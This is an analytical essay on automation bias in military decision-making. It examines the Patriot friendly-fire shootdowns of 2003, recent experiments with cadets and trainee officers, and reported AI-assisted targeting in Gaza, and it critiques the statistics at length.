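In other official accounts, including Hawley's own 2007 report, the system instead misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The two versions suggest different remedies. Better IFF may help software tell an aircraft from a missile, but a false track has no transponder to query, and the real aircraft's reply would not necessarily have appeared beside the false track.

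An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. CENTCOM eventually decided against punishment, and its spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### Friendly fire in 18% of engagements

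The Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18% for friendly fire comes from 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft.

The percentage is very unstable because there were so few engagements. One fewer shootdown would have made it 10%, and one more would have made it 25%. If the engagements were a random sample of Patriot's performance, the conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not a random sample, because they involved the same crews, software and airspace within a few weeks.

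The figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements. Other denominators give very different rates.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Friendly aircraft destroyed, out of all US Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 |
| Mistakes among engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 of 10 |
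| Mistakes among engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 of 1 |
| Friendly aircraft destroyed per coalition sortie | About 1 in 20,500 |

The breakdown by type of target is the most useful one for judging the crews' trust in Patriot. Its good record against ballistic missiles was little evidence that it could recognise an anti-radiation missile. The only target that a US battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, and the real anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar the next day was American.

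These figures exclude missiles that Patriot failed to engage. The Arms Control Association pointed out that an Army history of the war claimed nine interceptions out of nine but did not fully explain why the system had failed to target several other Iraqi missiles.

### A system built for a heavier attack

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, examined Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but the public summary describes the missile defence as a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. According to the summary, the data are often insufficient to establish exactly why the friendly fire happened.

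The board identified three general shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army, Navy and Air Force systems did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

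Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would still have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. With 60 batteries, each aircraft could also come into view many times, and the board thought there might have been millions of chances for error.

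Automatic operation was still reasonable for the kind of attack Patriot's designers had in mind. If dozens of missiles arrive together, an operator who examines each one may let some through, and Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary in that situation. The Army's mistake was to keep trusting the system as much when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

### Training crews to trust the software

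In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence center at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the Army had reached this point. He worried about an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

They traced the problem to well before the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the faults, and the information did not reach the training courses or operating procedures. Crews meanwhile learned from the Army's culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and crews who did them well believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in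 the key positions.

The crews showed automation bias, but they had no fair chance to know how accurate the system was. The Army had the test results and still taught them to trust the system unconditionally, so the bias was at least as much the Army's as the crews'.

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. An operator who always accepts the software's classification has no effect on the decision. Under the definition in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), an operator has positive human control only when the choice to shoot or hold fire rests on conscious reasoning.

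This argument explains the F/A-18 case fairly well. A tactical director who understood the batteries' mode would probably have given a different order. But the Army could also have protected an undertrained director by separating the command to ready a launcher from the release of a missile, and the machine had created the false track.

Training explains less about the Tornado shootdown. Expert operators would have seen the same symbol, received no IFF reply, and had the same poor link to headquarters. They might have known that the software could mistake a descending jet for a missile, and waited a few seconds longer. That might have saved the aircraft, but they would have been risking their own lives in case it was a missile. By contrast, the British board was confident that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement, however well or badly the Army had trained the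 Patriot crew.

So poor training helps explain why the human check caught neither error, but each shootdown also required a machine fault. The evidence doesn't show how much difference better training alone would have made, because none of these inquiries compared how well-trained and poorly trained crews responded to the same false tracks.

Hawley himself doubts that training is a complete answer. In 2017 he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous system, because humans are very poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods. Vane had described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. If Hawley is right, even a well-trained crew may provide much less supervision than its presence suggests, and the Army would also need to restrict when it uses automatic mode.

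### What the Army changed

The fastest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units. After the F/A-18's loss, it withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific approval for each engagement. Patriot did not fire again in that war. The rule prevented further friendly fire, but Hawley considers it impractical against ballistic missiles, which may arrive before anyone can get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more of them, so the rule was never tested against them in that war. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

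The British inquiry led to changes on the aircraft side. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. Work on both changes was under way by May 2004. The Defense Science Board had asked for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and a fix for Mode 4. It also wanted Patriot crews to have more control over engagements and to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

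The Army revised Patriot's software and tried out a new fire coordination center at battalion level. Hawley compares it to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team shares the picture. The new center was meant to take over firing decisions from the two people in each van, provided it could give them a better picture of the airspace without taking too long.

Hawley's team observed the operational test of the new software in 2006. Friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". His 2007 report gives no count, so it doesn't show whether the rate had fallen since 2003. The crews had again completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. This fits Hawley's argument, but the machine faults had also returned, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of training.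 The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the Army's standard provided. The request to release the software for use still largely ignored these problems.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses, and taught operators how to question a classification. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

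### Army and Navy practice

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They argued that differences in doctrine and training can make one organisation more prone to automation bias than another with similar technology. The Army's record before 2003 supports their account of Patriot.

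It is harder to conclude that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services use different systems in different places, with crews of different sizes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training. The large Aegis crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg also failed to catch fatal or near-fatal errors. Hawley found no mention of Vincennes in the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot, although the case was well known in his field.

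### Three American jets over Kuwait in 2026

Air defences again shot down friendly aircraft during the 2026 war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March. The shootdowns happened during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

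CENTCOM said that the cause was under investigation. Its statement establishes friendly fire but does not name the weapon or say how the jets were identified, so it leaves open whether a machine's advice played any part.

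## Experiments on cadets and soldiers

Unlike the Patriot inquiries, an experiment can give many people the same wrong advice and compare what they do. Researchers have recently run such experiments on American cadets, Israeli military personnel and Australian trainee officers. None found automation bias as strong as Skitka and Mosier had found in students and airline pilots, though partly because the newer experiments measured different things.

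### One round of the aircraft task

The American experiment began as a survey of the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

They first learned three features that distinguish the two types: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They then did five practice rounds without a time limit, and were told after each one whether they had been right. Ten scored rounds followed, five easier and five harder.

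In a scored round, the participant sees a partly obscured aircraft, has 7 or 10 seconds, and answers "friendly" or "enemy". The participant then reads that an AI algorithm or, in other rounds, a human analyst has identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. The message also includes a statement that this adviser has "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or that the testing and training are still under way. After seeing their first answer again, the participant gives a final one. In about one in nine rounds, the participant receives no advice and the first answer is final.

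The source of the advice, its description and its correctness all varied at random. The advice was therefore right only about half the time, which is no better than chance with two possible answers, however well tested the adviser was said to be. The participants did not know this and had little chance to find out, since they got feedback only during practice. The task therefore measures how people treat advice of unknown quality, not how they treat a machine they have worked with for months.

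### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, beginners' tendency to overestimate how well they understand a subject. The results matched the prediction. People with the least AI background were slightly more likely to be algorithm-averse, while automation bias appeared at lower levels of knowledge and levelled off among people with the most.

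The background score combined a two-question quiz with questions about how much participants had heard about AI, which applications they had used, and whether they could program. Background was not randomly assigned, so people who scored highly may also have differed in education or in how much effort they put into the survey. Few participants scored at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

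It is unclear how much this kind of knowledge would help an operator. One quiz question was which types of AI exist, and the correct answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Someone can know that without knowing when a particular aircraft classifier fails. The Patriot operators of 2003 would probably have gained more from learning that their system could mistake a descending jet for a missile.

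### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course and received a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

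The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

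The two sets of percentages differ because the first includes rounds in which the AI was right and a commission error was impossible. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, should have had wrong advice, and their 20 commission errors are 7.8% of 258. The same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. Both are close to the adjusted figures, which allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The adjusted figures are the better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people, because the unadjusted ones also depend on how often the advice is wrong.

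By either measure, the public made this mistake more than twice as often as the cadets did. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (4.4% to 12.1%). It still does not overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

The gap is therefore probably real, but it is much less clear that military training explains it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Somebody who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice from a source that seems competent. Many of the public's 143 "errors" may have been sensible decisions by people who knew they were guessing.

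Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation of the scores would have been about 22 percentage points, and among the public it was 25. Most of the variation in the public's scores could therefore have been luck, in which case the adjustment would have removed little of any real difference in skill.

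Skill also complicates the comparison in the other direction, because wrong advice can only mislead somebody whose first answer was right. If the cadets' first answers were right as often in the easier rounds as in practice, they had about 199 chances to abandon a right answer and did so about 10% of the time. On the same assumption, the public abandoned right answers about 35% of the time. So the cadets stuck to right answers much more than the headline figures suggest, as one would expect from people who could see that they were right.

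Another difference is that the cadets were American, while the public sample came from nine countries. The groups were also tested at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is right about identifying the pictures, but the question is how people respond to advice from an AI. Experience of chatbots that make confident mistakes could easily have changed that.

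The cadets did know more about AI, and they were more likely than the public to find it exciting but less likely to think it more accurate than people. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the public agreement led by about 27 points. The cadets' attitude would be a healthy one for an operator, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis separated cadets from the public. This is weak evidence against the knowledge curve, because the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed one that rises and then falls. But it also means that the study gives little direct support for attributing the cadets' performance to their knowledge of AI.

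The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rate hardly differed. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the difference is more informative than the levels.) It made no significant difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They seem to have judged the adviser by its credentials, which was reasonable, although the credentials in this experiment were worthless. An army that overstates how well it has tested a system could easily mislead such cadets.

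The experiment did not measure omission errors. When no advice arrived, participants had no second chance to answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice had made participants less careful.

### The 45% "algorithm aversion"

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

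These figures appear to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. The researchers define following the advice as switching to the answer it gives, so a cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, reads that the AI agrees, and keeps the answer is counted as rejecting correct advice.

The totals are hard to explain any other way. Of the cadets' 516 rounds, about 258 should have had correct advice, and the paper reports 229 cases of aversion. If all 229 were real, the cadets would have rejected correct advice 89% of the time, even though they had already identified most of the aircraft correctly themselves.

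A rough correction is possible if we again assume that 77% of the cadets' first answers were right. The right advice then contradicted them in only about 59 rounds. They switched in 29 of these and kept a wrong answer in about 30, so they rejected right advice in about half of the cases where it could have helped. But this share falls to a quarter if 85% of first answers were right, and rises to about two-thirds if 65% were.

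For the public, the same method gives a rejection rate of about 80% if their accuracy in the scored rounds matched the 52% they achieved in practice, and about 60% if it was 75%. The cadets may therefore have been less averse to correct advice than the public. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this but concluded that their data contradicted it. Counting only the rounds in which the advice differed from the first answer would settle whether the cadets were less averse.

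The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of a machine from confidence in one's own answer. This is a problem even for the rounds with real disagreement. Since the advice was no better than a coin toss, a participant would have been justified in ignoring all of it, but doing so would still have meant rejecting correct advice whenever it contradicted a wrong first answer.

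### The replica of an Israeli targeting system

The aircraft task involves only identification. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines decisions about whether to approve a strike. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler reconstructed the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for military targeting and used the reconstruction in two experiments.

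The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated decisions in which either an AI or human analysts supply the information about a target. If participants treat the same kind of information differently depending on its source, the researchers can attribute the difference to the participants' attitude towards the source.

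*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), an essay by one of the investigators, summarises the result. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, and this preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Neither the abstract nor the essay gives the size of the difference, which is an important omission because a gap of two percentage points would matter little in practice, while a gap of thirty would mean that participants reviewed the software's recommendations very differently.

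It makes sense that expected civilian harm would widen the gap. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the person who approves the strike has to make that judgement. Mistakenly approving a strike that threatens only its target may kill one innocent person, but the same mistake could kill many more if the strike destroys an occupied building. An approver could reasonably want better evidence when more people are at risk, and might feel more able to question a human officer about it than a piece of software.

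But a lower approval rate for the machine does not rule out automation bias. Suppose that only 60% of proposed strikes are justified, and that people approve 90% of the human officers' proposals and 80% of the AI's. They would be warier of the AI than of the officers but would still approve far too many of its recommendations. Comparing approval rates shows which source people prefer, but we also need to know how often each source is right to tell whether people rely on it too much.

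For the same reason, "algorithm aversion" may be too harsh a term for what the participants did. Their caution was a mistake if the software was at least as reliable as the officers. But someone who has worked with intelligence officers for years and has never seen the software's error rate has some reason to trust the officers more.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against the common claim that military personnel will defer to a targeting recommendation simply because it comes from a computer. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume this without evidence, though he also describes his work as a single study with clear limitations.

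Who approves a strike may matter as well as the source. A reader commented under Schneier's post that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If the comment describes the paper correctly, the protection provided by requiring a human to approve each strike depends on who that human is.

### Explanations and better judgement

*Black Box Warfare* also tested whether explaining the recommendations changed how people responded to them. According to the same comment, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and the human officers. According to the abstract, it also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations".

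The comment implies that the explanations appeared only in the second experiment. If so, comparing explained with unexplained recommendations means comparing two experiments, and other differences between them might account for some of the change. The gap could also have closed because people became more willing to approve the AI's targets, which would increase the number of strikes, or because they became less willing to approve the officers' targets, which would reduce it.

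The larger question is whether people who approve more of the AI's targets after reading an explanation are judging better or merely trusting more. Suppose that an operator reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and that approvals rise from 60 to 75 once explanations appear. These invented figures show two ways in which that could happen:

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved |
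| --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| With explanations, if only trust rises | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| With explanations, if judgement improves | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 |

An experiment that records only approvals would give the same result in both cases, even though one involves three times as many mistaken strikes. To tell them apart, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong and report approval rates for right and wrong recommendations separately. The summaries of the Israeli study describe approval, aversion and thoughtfulness, none of which measures whether participants caught errors. Even someone who thinks carefully about a bad explanation can be persuaded by it.

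Earlier research on explanations is mixed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that they can help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make people verify a machine's output independently. They warn that explanations that are simplistic or demand too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI.

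An explanation probably helps when it gives the operator something to check and checking it is quicker than starting from scratch, which would reconcile these findings. An operator can do little with a statement that a target "matches a known pattern of movement", but can use the time and place of a sighting to find the surveillance footage and see whether anyone was there. The three pieces of source data may well have been checkable in this way. But if the software shows only the data that support its recommendation, an operator who reads them carefully will become more confident whether or not the recommendation is right. The Navy's prototype display for air defence avoided this problem by listing the evidence both for and against a threat.

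### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Vision AI is software that detects objects in a video and labels them on the screen. The trainees seem to have more or less ignored it, and an explanation can't make any difference if operators ignore the machine altogether.

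Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. The trainee's orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared. In some clips the stranger eventually produced a rifle or a camera, and in others a gun or a phone. The trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the trainee shot a person who produced a weapon or spared one who did not.

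A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had an incorrect one, and a third had none. The first round, with 54 participants, found no significant effect of the labels. The researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it and repeated the experiment with 27 new participants. The labels again had no significant effect.

| | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
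| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions, clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Correct decisions, blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these percentages to the clips with rifles and cameras, but they average exactly to its overall results, so they appear to cover all the clips.)

In the blurred clips, the trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, almost certainly by chance. Even if one treats every decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about ±8 percentage points in the first round and ±12 in the second. Both intervals include a harmful effect of several points, and the first just includes one of 10 points, as large as the gap between the cadets and the public in the American study. The Australian experiment is better described as too small to find a moderate effect than as evidence that there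 is none.

The trainees also made enough mistakes that help could have been useful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the participants tended to hesitate before firing, because in the clear clips they were right 96.1% of the time when the correct action was to hold fire and only 68.9% when it was to shoot. They seem to have misread their own chart, whose caption says that it divides the results by the participants' decisions. If the caption is right, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct, compared with 68.9% of the decisions to shoot. To reach the overall accuracy of 77.6%, the trainees must then have fired in about two-thirds of the clips, shooting nearly everyone who was armed and about 40% of those who were not. With blurred video, the share of unarmed people shot rises to about half.

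The paper's statistical model supports this interpretation. It estimates that when a person in military clothing had an incorrect label, trainees made the correct decision 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees evidently took it for a weapon. A correct label should have helped most in the camera cases, but the published results average the labels' effect over armed and unarmed people, so they do not show whether correct labels saved any of the people with cameras.

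The trainees' accounts differ from the measured results. With blurred video, they reported that an incorrect label had hurt their decision in 45% of cases and that a correct one had helped in 38%. Some may have felt distracted or reassured by a label but made the same decision they would have made without it. They were also overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. Like the airline pilots in Mosier's experiment, they may not have been good judges of what influenced them.

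Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first visible mistake. Half of the labels were wrong, so about three in four participants would have seen a mistake within their first two labelled clips. Ignoring the labels from then on was a good decision, because their reliability was well below Wickens and Dixon's threshold of roughly 70%. The researchers now recommend setting the labels' reliability to 80% in future experiments.

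### Why the experiments differ

The three studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The American study compared two groups of people who received the same advice, the Israeli study compared two sources of advice, and the Australian study compared having advice with having none. The same soldier might be harder to mislead than a civilian, prefer a human officer's advice to a computer's, and ignore a computer that is wrong half the time.

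These results are harder to reconcile with the older experiments. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions about 65% of the time, whereas the cadets switched to wrong advice in about 8% of the rounds that offered it. One difference is that the cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had something to defend. A real console usually displays its label as soon as it has one, so the label is already part of the operator's first impression. If the order explains much of the difference, asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the machine's would be an easy way to protect against automation bias when they have time. It would also make them more likely to hold on to their own mistakes.

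Skitka's aid was also more reliable. It was right most of the time, while the advice in the American and Australian studies was right about half the time. People are unlikely to become complacent about such an unreliable machine over ten or twelve decisions.

Experimenters make their machines so unreliable because errors from a more reliable machine would take much longer to collect. The 236 cadets produced about 258 easier rounds with wrong AI advice, in sessions that typically took 12 minutes. If the AI erred once in 100 recommendations, a person who reviewed 200 would see two errors on average, so collecting 258 errors would take about 130 people, each working for an hour and forty minutes at 30 seconds per recommendation. That is feasible but much more expensive than a survey, and each session would still be short compared with a shift in an operations room.

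Time pressure was also milder than in combat. The Australian trainees found 20 seconds long enough to be boring, and some said they felt no urgency. The aircraft task was faster, but the participants, unlike the captain of the Vincennes, had no other tasks.

The stakes may matter most, but they do not always have the same effect. In the Israeli experiments, the cautious response to a doubtful recommendation was to refuse the strike. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, refusing to fire meant risking being killed by a missile. High stakes could therefore make people reject a machine's advice about a planned attack but follow the same machine's advice in self-defence. None of the three studies tested this directly. The Australian study came closest, because its gunners had colleagues to protect, and they fired at a great many harmless people.

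The participants also knew that nobody would die, which may have made them less careful than on an ordinary night shift, although knowing that researchers would examine their decisions may have had the opposite effect. They also had no commander waiting for targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the result can be just as bad even if no individual operator is biased. This is one way the Israeli results could be correct even if, as reported, officers in Gaza spent only seconds on each AI-generated target.

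## AI-generated targets in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began bombing Gaza the same day. By mid-December they had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023).

The debate about how the IDF chose so many targets so quickly centres on two decision-support systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

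Most of what the public knows about how analysts used Lavender comes from anonymous sources. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from knowing whether the same officer spoke to both publications.

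### From surveillance data to a target

Israeli intelligence keeps intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data in a shared store called "the pool". According to the Post, Gospel combines hundreds of algorithms that search this store for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas was using to hide its digging. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the IDF's stock of approved targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel was introduced, and that Gospel generated 100 a day.

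Lavender learns the characteristics of people the military already considers militants, searches for the same characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

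Human Rights Watch (2024) identified "positive unlabeled learning" as the probable method, based on a presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In this method, the training data labels some people as militants and leaves everyone else unlabeled, so it need not include anyone an analyst has confirmed as a civilian. A system trained this way has little data for distinguishing militants from civilians with suspicious habits.

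For a suspected junior militant, an analyst reportedly approved the name, and a program called "Where's Daddy?" then tracked his phone and alerted officers when he came home. After an assessment of the expected civilian harm, an aircraft bombed the house.

| Step | Basis for the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Gospel recommends sites to an analyst | The IDF's own statements |
| Software rates people by their resemblance to known militants, and officers set the threshold | A Unit 8200 officer's lecture in 2023; Human Rights Watch infers that he meant Lavender or a closely related tool |
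| Lavender marked about 37,000 people, and about 10% of its results were wrong | Unnamed officers |
| The analyst checked only that the target was male | Unnamed officers; the IDF says its rules require an independent examination |
| Software alerts officers when a target reaches a location | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function, but no further technical details |
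| Commanders applied fixed limits on civilian deaths | Unnamed officers; the IDF says it assesses each strike individually |

### What the reviewer checked in 20 seconds

At the start of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool, according to +972 Magazine's sources. About two weeks in, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone, and sources said the army essentially asked them to treat its output as an order.

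The 20-second figure comes from a senior officer, "B.", who said he spent that long on each target and handled dozens a day. A follow-up article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes the figure to "intelligence officers", but in the original investigation only B. gives it. Other sources did describe the same minimal check.

In those 20 seconds, B. confirmed that the target was a man, apparently by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. This check could catch a militant's wife using his phone, but not his son or brother. B. said that in most of Lavender's mistakes, the target had passed his phone to another man. The check could not distinguish a wrongly marked man from a militant, so spending five minutes on it instead of 20 seconds would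 have made no difference.

B.'s check seems to have been so short because of what the army asked him to verify. His workload does not explain it, because approving 60 names a day at 20 seconds each would have taken only 20 minutes. A full eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per name, though B. may have had other duties. The 20-second check was also only part of the approval, since permission to bomb still depended on a separate examination of civilian harm.

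The sources disagree about when this happened. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs, which would be at about the time the army approved Lavender's list. Another said that the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. The number of people who died after a 20-second check depends heavily on which source is right.

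### The military's account

The IDF denied to +972 Magazine that it had a kill list or used AI to incriminate people. It called its software "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. In a reply to the Guardian quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani also defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024).

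The word "database" is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's lecture, in which he said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. But he also insisted that people made the final decisions, which is consistent with the IDF's claim that a human review followed.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He thinks both accounts could be true if the IDF is describing how its procedure should work and the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and Gal Dahan describe the software's output as a very preliminary step. They say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the target in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject the target.

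Elliott also argues that diligent review was implausible at the pace of the bombing. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about 10 lawyers were available to review them at any one time. Yet 10 lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, and he accepts that the IDF had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, commented under the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. The pace is good evidence of haste, but it reveals little about how analysts treated Lavender, because those 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's list.

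NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an IDF statement that the goal of Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high rate of agreement would be impressive only if analysts reached their conclusions before seeing the recommendation.

### What a 10% error rate means for 37,000 names

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Even if 10% is a fair estimate for the whole list, it is not exact. If the sample contained 300 names, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people.

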